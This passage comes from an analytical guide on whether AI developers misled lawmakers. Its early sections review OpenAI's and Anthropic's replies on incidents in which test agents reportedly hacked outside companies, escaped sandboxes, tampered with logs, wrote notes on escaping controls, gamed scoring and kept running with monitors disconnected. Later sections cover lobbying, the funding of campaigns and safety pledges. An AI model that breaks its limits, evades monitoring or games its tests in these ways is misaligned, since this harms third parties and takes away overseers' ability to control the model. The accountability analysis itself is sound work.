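| 5 | When OpenAI could have halted the incident | Partly | Its new monitoring would have raised an alarm over a day before the breach; it doesn't say which earlier signals should have been enough |
| 6 | Whether anyone had warned the company | Unanswered | Nothing |
| 7 | How it will prevent a repeat, and whether it guarantees this | Partly | A long plan, but no guarantee, and nothing on pausing work on self-improving AI |
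| 8 | How it monitored the agents | Partly | An account of the gaps, but nothing on reports that monitors had been disconnected |
| 9 | Whether it knew the model could move between servers | Partly | The alerts of 27 June and 5 July, without a direct answer |
| 10 | When it first learned that models could escape sandboxes | Partly | A sighting in late May, which it doesn't say was the first |
| 11 | How it had classified the models' dangers | Unanswered | Nothing |
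| 12 | The agents' objective, instructions and scoring | Partly | A long explanation of the cheating, but not the instructions |
| 13 | How often internal models broke their limits in the past year | Unanswered | No count |
| 14 | What safety training and tools the models had | Referred | Reduced safeguards, and a list of tools and credentials |
| 15 | Whether any model tried to undermine oversight | Partly | Notes and log tampering, but not the notes on escaping controls that Reuters had reported |
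| 16 | What new software flaws the models found | Partly | Several flaws and whom it told, but no total |
| 17 | Which accounts agents used in other tests | Partly | Some use of Hugging Face accounts in May, without saying whether these were the ones |
| 18 | Whether there were other incidents, and whether it has found them all | Partly | Some others, but no assurance that the list is complete |
| 19 | What training it paused, and why resuming was safe | Partly | What it stopped and its conditions for restarting, but no evidence that restarting was safe |
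| 20 | Whether its next model is related to those involved | Partly | A relative of the next model attacked OpenAI's own systems; no word on the main research model |
| 21 | Its rules for reporting incidents | Partly | An incident plan exists; not whether staff followed it or told any agency |
| 22 | How it will comply with its own safety framework | Partly | New safeguards, but not how they meet the framework |
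| 23 | What it still doesn't know | Partly | Open questions listed by METR, but no list of its own |

The totals are 0 answered, 2 referred, 17 partly answered and 4 unanswered. Both "referred" marks are generous, because OpenAI didn't name the research model or describe its safety training in detail. The zero means only that Casar's account doesn't show any complete answers in the letter itself.

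These totals don't support a headline such as "OpenAI answered none of Congress's questions". Twelve of the questions have lettered parts, 33 in total, and missing one part is enough to lower a question's mark. OpenAI covered most of question 1, giving the times of some events to the minute, but said very little on question 21. Anyone who reports the totals should also report the gaps.

Question 1 also cleared up a misleading sentence in OpenAI's July disclosure. After describing how a model had got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected the break-in itself. The members asked whether it had found the breach before or after Hugging Face did. The technical report shows that OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned different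 activity, on OpenAI's own network. The July disclosure did credit Hugging Face with detecting and containing the attack, so a careful reader could have avoided the mistake.

Question 20 dealt with a similar problem. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had been "involved in exploiting Hugging Face". That may well be true, but on 19 July a model related to Astra, OpenAI's next model, had used material left over from the attack to regain administrator control of Artifactory. Someone worried about the next release would have wanted to know this. OpenAI disclosed it only in the August report, but that was before it replied to Congress, so the reply can't be faulted for hiding it.

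Altman had also said on a podcast that OpenAI "paused training", and question 19 asked whether he meant all models. By 18 August the company was saying it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The technical report listed the research model and models derived from it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) added that the company had delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which its most advanced models learn by trial and error. Altman's phrase sounded broader than what the company had done, though it wasn't false.

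Three of the four unanswered questions are about facts that only OpenAI has. Two of these facts are counts of how often its models got onto the internet without permission and how often in a year its internal models broke their limits. Without them, Congress can't tell whether the Hugging Face incident was a freak event or the worst of many. A 9 September letter published by Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) quotes what an OpenAI employee told Time about related incidents inside the company. The third fact is the models' classification under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. If OpenAI had classified the research model before the test, it could answer in a few lines.

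OpenAI also already knew about the reports of disconnected monitors in question 8, because attorneys general from 15 states had cited them in a letter to Altman on 4 August (State attorneys general, 2026). Casar wrote that no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied them". OpenAI could easily have denied the reports if they were wrong, though a company may also stay silent because it is still finding out whether such reports are true.

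OpenAI had an arguable case for withholding the logs, because the agents had posted working passwords and attack methods on the message board, and publishing everything could have helped criminals. But OpenAI could have reduced that risk by removing sensitive passages or showing the logs to congressional staff in private. The risk is also a weaker reason for withholding the instructions that OpenAI gave the agents. Forlini noticed that these were missing too, and OpenAI didn't respond when she asked about them.

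Casar's follow-up also contains some loose claims. He wrote that OpenAI let its tests continue after both the 27 June and the 5 July alerts. It did so in June, but in July it shut down the compromised server and revoked the agents' credentials before resuming two days later. He also wrote that METR and Redwood could study the period from 26 June to 13 July, whereas Forlini gives it as 7 to 13 July. His complaint holds either way, because neither period includes May, when the message board began.

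### The warnings that OpenAI left out

The most serious gap is in OpenAI's answer to question 6, which was whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of the danger of something like this happening. In their October letter, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the models' release on schedule. The members wrote that OpenAI didn't mention any of this in its August reply (Constantin).

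The question covered complaints about monitoring, although OpenAI's lawyers could argue that such a complaint isn't a prediction that agents will break into another company. The main danger of poor monitoring during a hacking test is that nobody will notice when an agent goes too far, and that is what happened. Question 8 also asked whether OpenAI left models unmonitored by default during evaluations and, if so, why. If the Times is right, the executives had given speed as the reason.

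The two employees and the executives they spoke to knew about the warnings, but that doesn't establish that the people who drafted the reply did. Altman received the members' letter, but the account doesn't say whether he was one of those executives. Still, a company that gets a direct question about warnings has to ask its senior staff before it can answer. If the drafters never asked, they were careless, but it would be much harder to defend if they asked, heard about the warnings and left them out. The drafts of the reply, and any emails that collected material for question 6, would show which happened.

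To judge whether the rest of the reply was misleading without the warnings, we have to look at the documents it cited. In the technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had been weak. It wrote that it had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding rather than research, and that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Both statements may be true, and the signals OpenAI meant were events in May, June and July, not complaints from staff. But a reader would probably conclude that the weakness was an oversight noticed only afterwards. That conclusion is false if two employees had pointed out the weakness and executives had decided to go ahead anyway.

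The difference matters because the members had said they were looking for negligence, and a company that ignores a warning is more negligent than one taken by surprise. The warning also concerned something that could have made a practical difference. On the day of the October letter, OpenAI reported that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

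There is less evidence that anyone relied on the omission. Casar rejected the reply within two days, but his list of nine open points, which he presented as examples, didn't include question 6. On the same day, he told Anthropic that it had failed to answer the same question. He or his staff may have missed the gap in OpenAI's reply, which is easy to do when the answers are spread over a conference talk and several long reports.

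OpenAI's strongest defence is its overall openness. Before the members wrote, it had published its July disclosure and two updates. Its researchers had also told Black Hat that agents had exploited its testing infrastructure weeks before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which METR called "an excellent precedent". It also volunteered embarrassing facts that a company set on hiding its failures would probably have left out, including the late-May sighting and the advice not to stop the test on 27 June. A letter from individual members of Congress isn't a subpoena, so OpenAI could have declined to answer any question.

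But it could have declined openly, by writing that it would not discuss internal complaints. The members would then have known that the question was still open. On the present evidence, a committee lawyer could write that OpenAI's reply was incomplete on a material point, and that the documents it relied on gave a misleading impression if the Times account is correct. To go further, the lawyer would need the warnings themselves and proof that someone involved in the reply had seen them. (Whether a knowingly false reply would be a crime is a separate legal question.)

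### Anthropic's reply

Casar's group wrote to Anthropic on the same day about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies without its knowledge (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). Anthropic answered on 24 August, the deadline. It also withheld its logs, and Casar (2026) wrote in his reply that it had failed to answer most of the questions fully.

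Anthropic did disclose some unflattering facts. The earliest incident happened in April, and the company missed it for about three months. It started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It also told the members that its model Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

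The gaps in Anthropic's answers resemble those in OpenAI's. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but it didn't say which models and months these covered or confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. It also didn't say how often its internal models had broken out of their limits in the past year, or how close one model had come to obtaining money. It assured the members that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. He is right, and the same objection applies to OpenAI's statements about its production safeguards.

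| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the letter of 10 August | 31 August, a week late | 24 August, on time |
| Logs | Withheld | Withheld |
| Full technical report by the time of its reply | Yes | No |
| Outside review | Published on 26 August | Promised, by METR |
| Count of times internal models broke their limits | Not given | Not given |
| Whether anyone had warned it | Not answered | Not answered |

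Anthropic replied more punctually, but OpenAI had published far more by the time it replied, and Rep. Casar asked Anthropic to commit to a report "of comparable depth". Both companies skipped the question about warnings. A newspaper has reported warnings at OpenAI that would have belonged in its answer. Casar didn't cite any such warning at Anthropic, so we know only that it didn't answer the question. He gave both companies until 15 September to complete their answers, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

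### The Senate inquiry

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. He sent Altman 16 questions and told the company to provide answers and documents by 1 October, according to the Deccan Chronicle. He accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report and called its decision to continue testing "reckless". The press coverage dates from the opening of the inquiry and doesn't show whether OpenAI met the deadline or what the subcommittee has found.

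Hawley's central charge is that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company knew about the message boards by May, and that its leadership approved restarting the tests in July without understanding what the agents were doing. OpenAI says that a team saw the activity in late May, but that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July incident.

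Both can be true, because one team in a company may know something that its leaders don't. But the subcommittee could press OpenAI on a weak point in its account. According to the technical report, the responders who investigated the alert of 27 June linked it to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board. This was eight days before the July incident, and these were security responders rather than a research team. If the leaders were unaware in July, the news must have failed to reach them twice. OpenAI's reply to Casar cited its blog post, a shorter document whose timeline skips from 26 June to 4 July and omits the alert.

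Hawley's subcommittee should ask for the responders' notes from 27 June, which would show what they understood that day and whom they told. It should also ask for the record of who approved the restart on 7 July and any message in which the two employees raised concerns about monitoring.

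## Testing public positions and promises against conduct

A developer can answer every question a legislator asks and still mislead officials by saying publicly that it wants regulation while working privately to prevent it. To check for this, investigators can arrange the company's statements, requests, payments and actions by date and ask whether together they are consistent with the company being sincere, as they often are.

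### OpenAI's call for licensing

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Five weeks later, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published documents from the European Commission in which OpenAI asked for changes to the EU AI Act that would reduce its own duties. Perrigo wrote that OpenAI did this "even as" it publicly called for stronger rules.

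The dates weaken that contrast. OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in June 2022, and the company made its main request in a seven-page white paper that September, eight months before Altman testified. The request also concerned weaker models. OpenAI objected to treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", which would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Someone could sincerely believe both that GPT-3 didn't need these duties and that much more powerful models would need a licence.

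In the white paper, OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment covering AI text and images that could pass for human work. It argued that another part of the Act, which required companies to label such content, was enough. It also wanted exemptions for uses like drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and permission to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to one OpenAI wanted. The company told Perrigo that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

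Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now read the white paper as a plea to "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted of its precautions but opposed making them a legal minimum. His criticism fits much of the paper, although OpenAI did accept the labelling rule as law.

OpenAI's description of a safeguard at a meeting with the Commission on 31 March 2023 is a better candidate for a misleading statement. According to the official record, a staff member said the company could adjust its AI's instructions so that it refused to explain, for example, how to make dangerous substances. This was true, but users can sometimes get past such refusals with the right prompts. If nobody at the meeting mentioned that, the officials may have left with too much confidence in the safeguard. The record doesn't settle whether anyone did, because it is a summary and its writer could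 have left out a caveat.

OpenAI's conduct on SB 53 is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. The law doesn't require a licence and asks for much less than Altman had, so a company that wanted licensing should have found its duties easy to accept. Yet OpenAI was among those with concerns about the bill in 2025. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, thezvi takes the harsh view that OpenAI quietly lobbies against bills that "largely match" what Altman has publicly asked for.

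OpenAI's usual explanation is that the federal government should regulate frontier models, as it argued in its letter against SB 1047. This fits the testimony, in which Altman asked Congress for a national agency. The explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had then pressed Congress to create one. A committee could ask which licensing bill the company has lobbied for since May 2023 and check the answer against its federal lobbying disclosures.

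The New Yorker investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, also alleges that in the summer of 2017 Altman privately warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings, and after one he promised an official evidence that he never sent. Altman told the magazine that he didn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

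If the account is right, a developer made a factual claim to officials about a foreign danger, couldn't support it, and stood to gain if they believed it. This is the clearest example here of the opposite accusation, that developers exaggerate danger. But the officials rightly asked for proof, and there is no sign that OpenAI got the money.

### Anthropic's support for regulation

Anthropic says it wants governments to regulate AI, and it has endorsed at least one specific law, SB 53. Critics can point to three occasions when it asked for less regulation.

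On SB 1047, Anthropic asked that penalties apply mostly after a catastrophe, so that companies could adapt their safety practices. It wrote its favourable letter to Governor Newsom only after Senator Wiener had accepted much of this. Its position changed after the bill did, as you would expect if its stated objections were its real ones. The letter didn't endorse the original bill, and Anthropic didn't claim that it did.

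Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has attacked its conduct on New York's RAISE Act. The public part of that conduct is Jack Clark's list of objections, which included the disputed sentence about "smaller companies". Clark's other complaints, about broad definitions and the 72-hour deadline, are ordinary disagreements over drafting and are consistent with Anthropic's support for SB 53, which the final RAISE Act closely follows. To show a contradiction, a critic would need to find out whether Anthropic's representatives asked for anything in Albany that went beyond what Clark had posted.

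The third and most awkward case is a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required model evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

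Sending members of Congress a draft in confidence isn't deceptive, since they presumably knew who had sent it. But if the clause on state laws covered SB 53, Anthropic was privately asking Congress to override a law it had publicly endorsed. Careless drafting could explain this, although lawyers tend to be careful with such clauses. If the rewritten text leaves SB 53 and the RAISE Act alone, that will be some evidence in Anthropic's favour. Earlier drafts and the accompanying emails would be better evidence, because Anthropic wrote them before the leak.

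### When opposing a bill becomes inconsistent

A company can support regulation and still oppose a particular bill. Its stated support becomes suspect when its objections would apply to any bill that imposed a duty, or when it raises a new objection each time lawmakers address the last one. An official can prepare for this by asking a developer early on to put in writing a bill it would accept, then comparing its later requests with that text.

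OpenAI's record on children's safety shows how such a comparison might go. In 2025 its lobbyists opposed AB 1064, a California bill on chatbots for children that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored and that Newsom vetoed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. But OpenAI does sometimes back a particular state bill. On 28 August 2026 it wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, was one of SB 1119's three authors.

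The letter added that SB 1119 builds on safety measures that the company "has long supported". A researcher can check this by comparing the bill's provisions with those that OpenAI's lobbyists fought in 2025. The claim is false for any provision that appears on both lists. It would hardly have misled Newsom, who had vetoed the earlier bill himself, but a new aide might have believed it.

### Money under another name

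A company that wants to influence officials without being seen can fund a super PAC with a neutral name, a nonprofit that passes the money on, or a coalition whose members have better reputations. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but when the donor is a nonprofit, the report may name only the nonprofit, not its funders. The sponsor is concealed if an official still can't find out who paid after a reasonable amount of checking.

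By that standard, Leading the Future is not concealed, though voters can't tell from its name who funds it. Reporters have identified its main donors. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* names Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. By June 2026 the group had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

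Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Estimates of the group's spending against him vary by date. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* put it at $1.95 million early in the campaign. Newsday (2026) carried an Associated Press figure of more than $7 million before the vote, and NOTUS reported roughly $8 million afterward.

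Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, but the AI money may not have been the reason, since a super PAC backed by Bloomberg had spent $10 million promoting Lasher. Bores had warned that the AI money would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress. He was complaining of intimidation, which works only if lawmakers know who is paying.

Brockman's donation also doesn't prove what OpenAI wants. He gave as an individual, and an official shouldn't treat his views as the company's without asking the company. Still, if OpenAI's lobbyists tell a legislator that the company welcomes sensible state laws, the legislator can reasonably ask why Brockman, its president, is paying for a campaign against someone who wrote one.

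Pro-safety groups deserve the same scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and "pro-innovation" groups had spent $22 million. The largest pro-safety group, Public First Action, funds a network of super PACs. Transformer describes it as "at least partly" funded by Anthropic, which leaves its other funders, if any, unidentified. Public First Action also gave Transformer a poll that showed Bores one point ahead of Lasher. Transformer named the group as the source, so readers could take its interest into account.

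### The child-safety coalition

The 2026 reports about OpenAI and a coalition of child-safety groups describe something closer to concealment. The coalition campaigned for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed California ballot measure that would have required AI companies to use technology to estimate users' ages and would have added protections for children. OpenAI had publicly backed the measure in a joint announcement with Common Sense Media on 9 January (Common Sense Media, 2026), but its role in the coalition was less obvious.

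The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI had paid for the entire coalition and that some of its members hadn't known. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises the story, says the coalition didn't mention OpenAI in its messages to child-safety groups or on its website. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the organisers weren't exactly lying, "but they're sending emails that are pretty misleading". OpenAI didn't answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

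Other retellings add details and stronger language. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a "front group" that lawyers working for OpenAI founded. A blog by Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, says the February emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and that OpenAI appeared only in small print on an attached flyer. It says the small print was gone by the coalition's public launch on 17 March, and that two of the fourteen member organisations resigned after learning who was paying. The blog is useful as a lead to the Standard's reporting but can't replace it. Anyone relying on these details should get the emails and both versions of the flyer.

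A public record helps OpenAI somewhat. On 22 January the company signed a California campaign form, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), on which the committee's name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". An Assembly aide who looked up the committee could therefore have learned who was behind it almost two months before the launch. (The form also contains the figure $61,000,000,000. This isn't a donation. It appears to be the capital that another OpenAI company holds in the one that signed the form.)

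OpenAI disclosed its sponsorship to the state, but the coalition kept it out of the places where members and the public would look. If the Standard's account of the emails is right, the accusation that child-safety groups were misled is strong. The accusation about officials is weaker, because they had both the January announcement and the filing. But a legislator who saw a list of child-safety organisations would naturally have taken it as independent support, and some of those organisations might not have been on it if they had known who was paying.

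The groups had reason to be wary of OpenAI. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and other organisations urged the company to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. A child-safety group might have supported the measure anyway, but it would have wanted to know that the company being sued was paying for the campaign.

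### The White House commitments

Promises to officials can take the place of a law, so it matters whether companies keep them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, each quoted word for word from the commitments, such as "Internal red-teaming" (having staff attack a model to find its weaknesses). They searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. For each indicator, a company got one point if the documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero otherwise.

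Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. This is modest for yes-or-no scoring, since random guesses would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team settled the disputed scores by discussion.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
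| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the others in private and score zero on them. This matters most for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero there, but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

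(The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the first is possible. There were three indicators, eleven companies got none, and no company got all three, so the average can't be higher than about 21%.)

Points were also sometimes easy to get. The commitment to watermark AI-made audio and images, so that people can recognise them, had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies whose models don't make audio or images got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other actions worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

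Officials should be especially careful with OpenAI's top score. The company received the point for advancing AI safety research in a year when it disbanded a safety team it had promised computing power. The scoring rules excluded press reports and leaks, so the accusation that OpenAI had deprived the team of that computing power couldn't count against it.

No later study seems to have rescored the companies, so the figures are two years out of date. The companies also promised to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, so a developer accused of breaking one today might reply that SB 53 or the EU AI Act has replaced it. An official who wants a firmer answer can ask for documents, as five senators did in 2024 when they asked OpenAI how it planned to meet its commitments.

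### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The most closely examined promise by an AI developer is one OpenAI made in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a new team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, mostly from specialised chips, and safety researchers need it for their experiments. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

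Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets each quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

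In July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, began a letter to Altman by asking whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported, although the promise had changed since it was made.

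| | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, July 2023 | Computing power secured by then | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | Computing power secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | Several years |

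The senators overstated the commitment, because 20% of OpenAI's current computing power would have been far more than 20% of what it had a year earlier. Kwon described the amount correctly in his reply, but he also wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", which is half true. OpenAI had said from the start that several teams would contribute, so critics who say it promised all the computing power to one team are mistaken. But it had promised the power for work on one problem. The 2023 announcement described this work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, whereas Kwon's wording would let OpenAI count that existing work toward the 20%.

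On this point, OpenAI gave senators an inaccurate account of its promise. The account was material because it answered their first question and described a promise much easier to keep than the one OpenAI had made. Kwon also gave no figure for what OpenAI had allocated. The senators are less likely to have relied on his answer. They had cited Kahn's article in their letter, so they knew what the former staff were saying, and they could look up the original announcement.

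It is hard to tell whether OpenAI has broken the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until a large allocation in the fourth year. The four years don't end until July 2027.

The New Yorker later reported a more exact figure from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They said the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher added that most of this was on the oldest chips. thezvi treats this as proof that OpenAI broke its word, but the 1% to 2% reported and the 20% promised are shares of different totals.

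Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later. The pledge would then be for 20 units. A team with 1% to 2% of the later total would have had 3 to 6 units, which is far too little if the pledge meant 20 units every year but about right if it meant 5 units a year. OpenAI's real growth could make the team's share look better or worse. We could settle whether OpenAI kept its pledge if we knew how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has given to superintelligence alignment in each quarter since. OpenAI has both figures, and any committee that takes up the senators' question should ask for them.

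### Showing that a promise was insincere

A broken promise doesn't prove that the company never meant to keep it. OpenAI might have intended to provide the computing power and then found that it needed the chips for ChatGPT. A promise is insincere if the people who made it didn't intend to keep it or knew that they couldn't, so evidence of insincerity has to be about what they thought at the time.

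The most suggestive evidence about the 20% pledge is a remark that the New Yorker attributes to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. When Leike complained about the shortage, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she already thought so in July 2023 and told the people who approved the announcement, they promised the public something they had been told was unrealistic. But she may have reached that view only later, when she saw how much computing power the company's products were using. Leike also told the magazine that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", which describes its effect on staff but doesn't show that anyone made it for that purpose.

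Kahn's sources disagree about the timing of the shortage. Five of them said it got worse after November 2023, when the board briefly dismissed Altman with Sutskever's support. This suggests that the company's priorities, or the team's standing, changed after the promise. Another source said the shortage was there from the start. If executives were refusing requests in the first weeks, it is less likely that they ever set the chips aside.

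The computing budget for the third quarter of 2023 would be the best document to get. OpenAI would have been preparing it at about the time of the announcement, and a company that meant to hand over a fifth of its chips would have had to take them from somebody else. If the budget shows a large allocation that executives later cut, the promise was probably sincere and they broke it. If it shows no allocation, they may still have planned to deliver most of the computing power near the end of the promised period, but then there should be a schedule. An email from before the announcement showing that an executive was warned the figure was impossible and chose to publish it anyway would be close to proof that the promise was insincere.

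## Weighing the witnesses and judging intent

A committee lawyer or reporter usually has one or two people's accounts, a denial from the company, and perhaps a document that bears on the matter indirectly. They rarely have an email proving that someone knew a statement was false. How much weight an account deserves depends on how much more likely the person was to give it if the accusation is true than if it is false. Someone who would have accused the company either way tells us very little, even if they are sincere.

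### Questions for an accuser

A committee should first establish the accuser's access, meaning what he or she saw, heard or wrote. A witness can report words, documents and events, but nobody can observe another person's intentions, so "she knew it was false" is always an inference. A committee can check an engineer's claim that "I sent her the results on Monday", but not his claim that "everybody knew", even if he worked down the hall from her.

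Incentives need more care because they can make a witness more or less credible. A former employee who still holds equity loses money if his accusation hurts the company, which makes him more credible, while a job at a rival gives him a reason to exaggerate. Someone who testifies in a lawsuit has usually prepared with one side's lawyers. A legislator with a bill to pass benefits if the public thinks its opponents are liars, and a company with shares to sell has a reason to sound reassuring. An incentive to mislead makes a false account more likely, but the account may still be true, so it helps to set aside everything that depends on the witness's word and see what is left. A genuine email is nearly as good from an enemy of the company as from a friend, but an enemy may hand over only the worst message, so it helps to see the whole thread.

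When a source is anonymous, readers can't check the source's access or incentives and have to trust that the reporter did. They can look for signs of care, such as a description of the source's position or a mention of documents that the reporter saw. The "four people" cited in one story may also include the "three people" cited in another. A committee is better placed than a newspaper because it can learn a witness's name in confidence and take testimony under oath.

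Hindsight distorts honest memories. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to the things that happened. A former employee who recalls "warning them this would happen" may likewise have raised a milder worry among several others. The original messages from that month would show how specific the warning was and how many other warnings were about things that never happened.

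It also matters who could have spoken and didn't. Suppose that 1,000 people have left a company, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of wrongly accusing it of deceiving officials. The chance of at least one such accusation is then about 86%, even if the company is innocent. An accusation from some former employee is therefore almost worthless as evidence until we consider what that person knows. Silence is weak evidence too, because non-disparagement agreements and fear of retaliation keep people quiet, and people who think the company behaved well seldom resign in order to defend it.

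The last thing to check is whether two accounts share one origin. For instance, several outlets retold WIRED's story about OpenAI's economists in stronger wording but added no witnesses. Each person should be able to answer "How do you know?", and following those answers back should lead to somebody who was there. Shared mistakes and unusual phrases are good signs of copying.

### Questions for a denial

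A company's denial should be tested the same way. The spokesperson usually has no first-hand knowledge, so it helps to ask whom he spoke to and which records he read. Three executives who repeat a line from the communications office count as one source. The company also chooses which employees talk to reporters, and is unlikely to choose those who agree with the accuser.

Denials can be narrower than they sound. When Sam Altman told the New Yorker that he didn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly the way it reported, he left open the possibility that he had said something similar. Someone who says "We strongly disagree with this characterisation" is disputing an interpretation, possibly without denying any of the facts.

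Nearly every company denies a serious accusation, whether or not it is true, so a flat denial is weak evidence. So is "no comment", which is standard legal advice. A denial is more informative when it includes a fact that outsiders can check and that would be hard to invent, such as a dated record showing that the speaker had received different information. The company has most of the records, so if it is innocent it can often show that easily. If it has the decisive document and keeps refusing to show it even in confidence, that counts somewhat against it, but privacy, security and pending lawsuits are sometimes real reasons to refuse.

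### An example with invented numbers

Larkfield, the invented developer, tells a senate committee that its new model has never left its test environment, but the model had done so a week earlier. It is unclear whether the policy director who made the statement knew. The numbers below are also invented.

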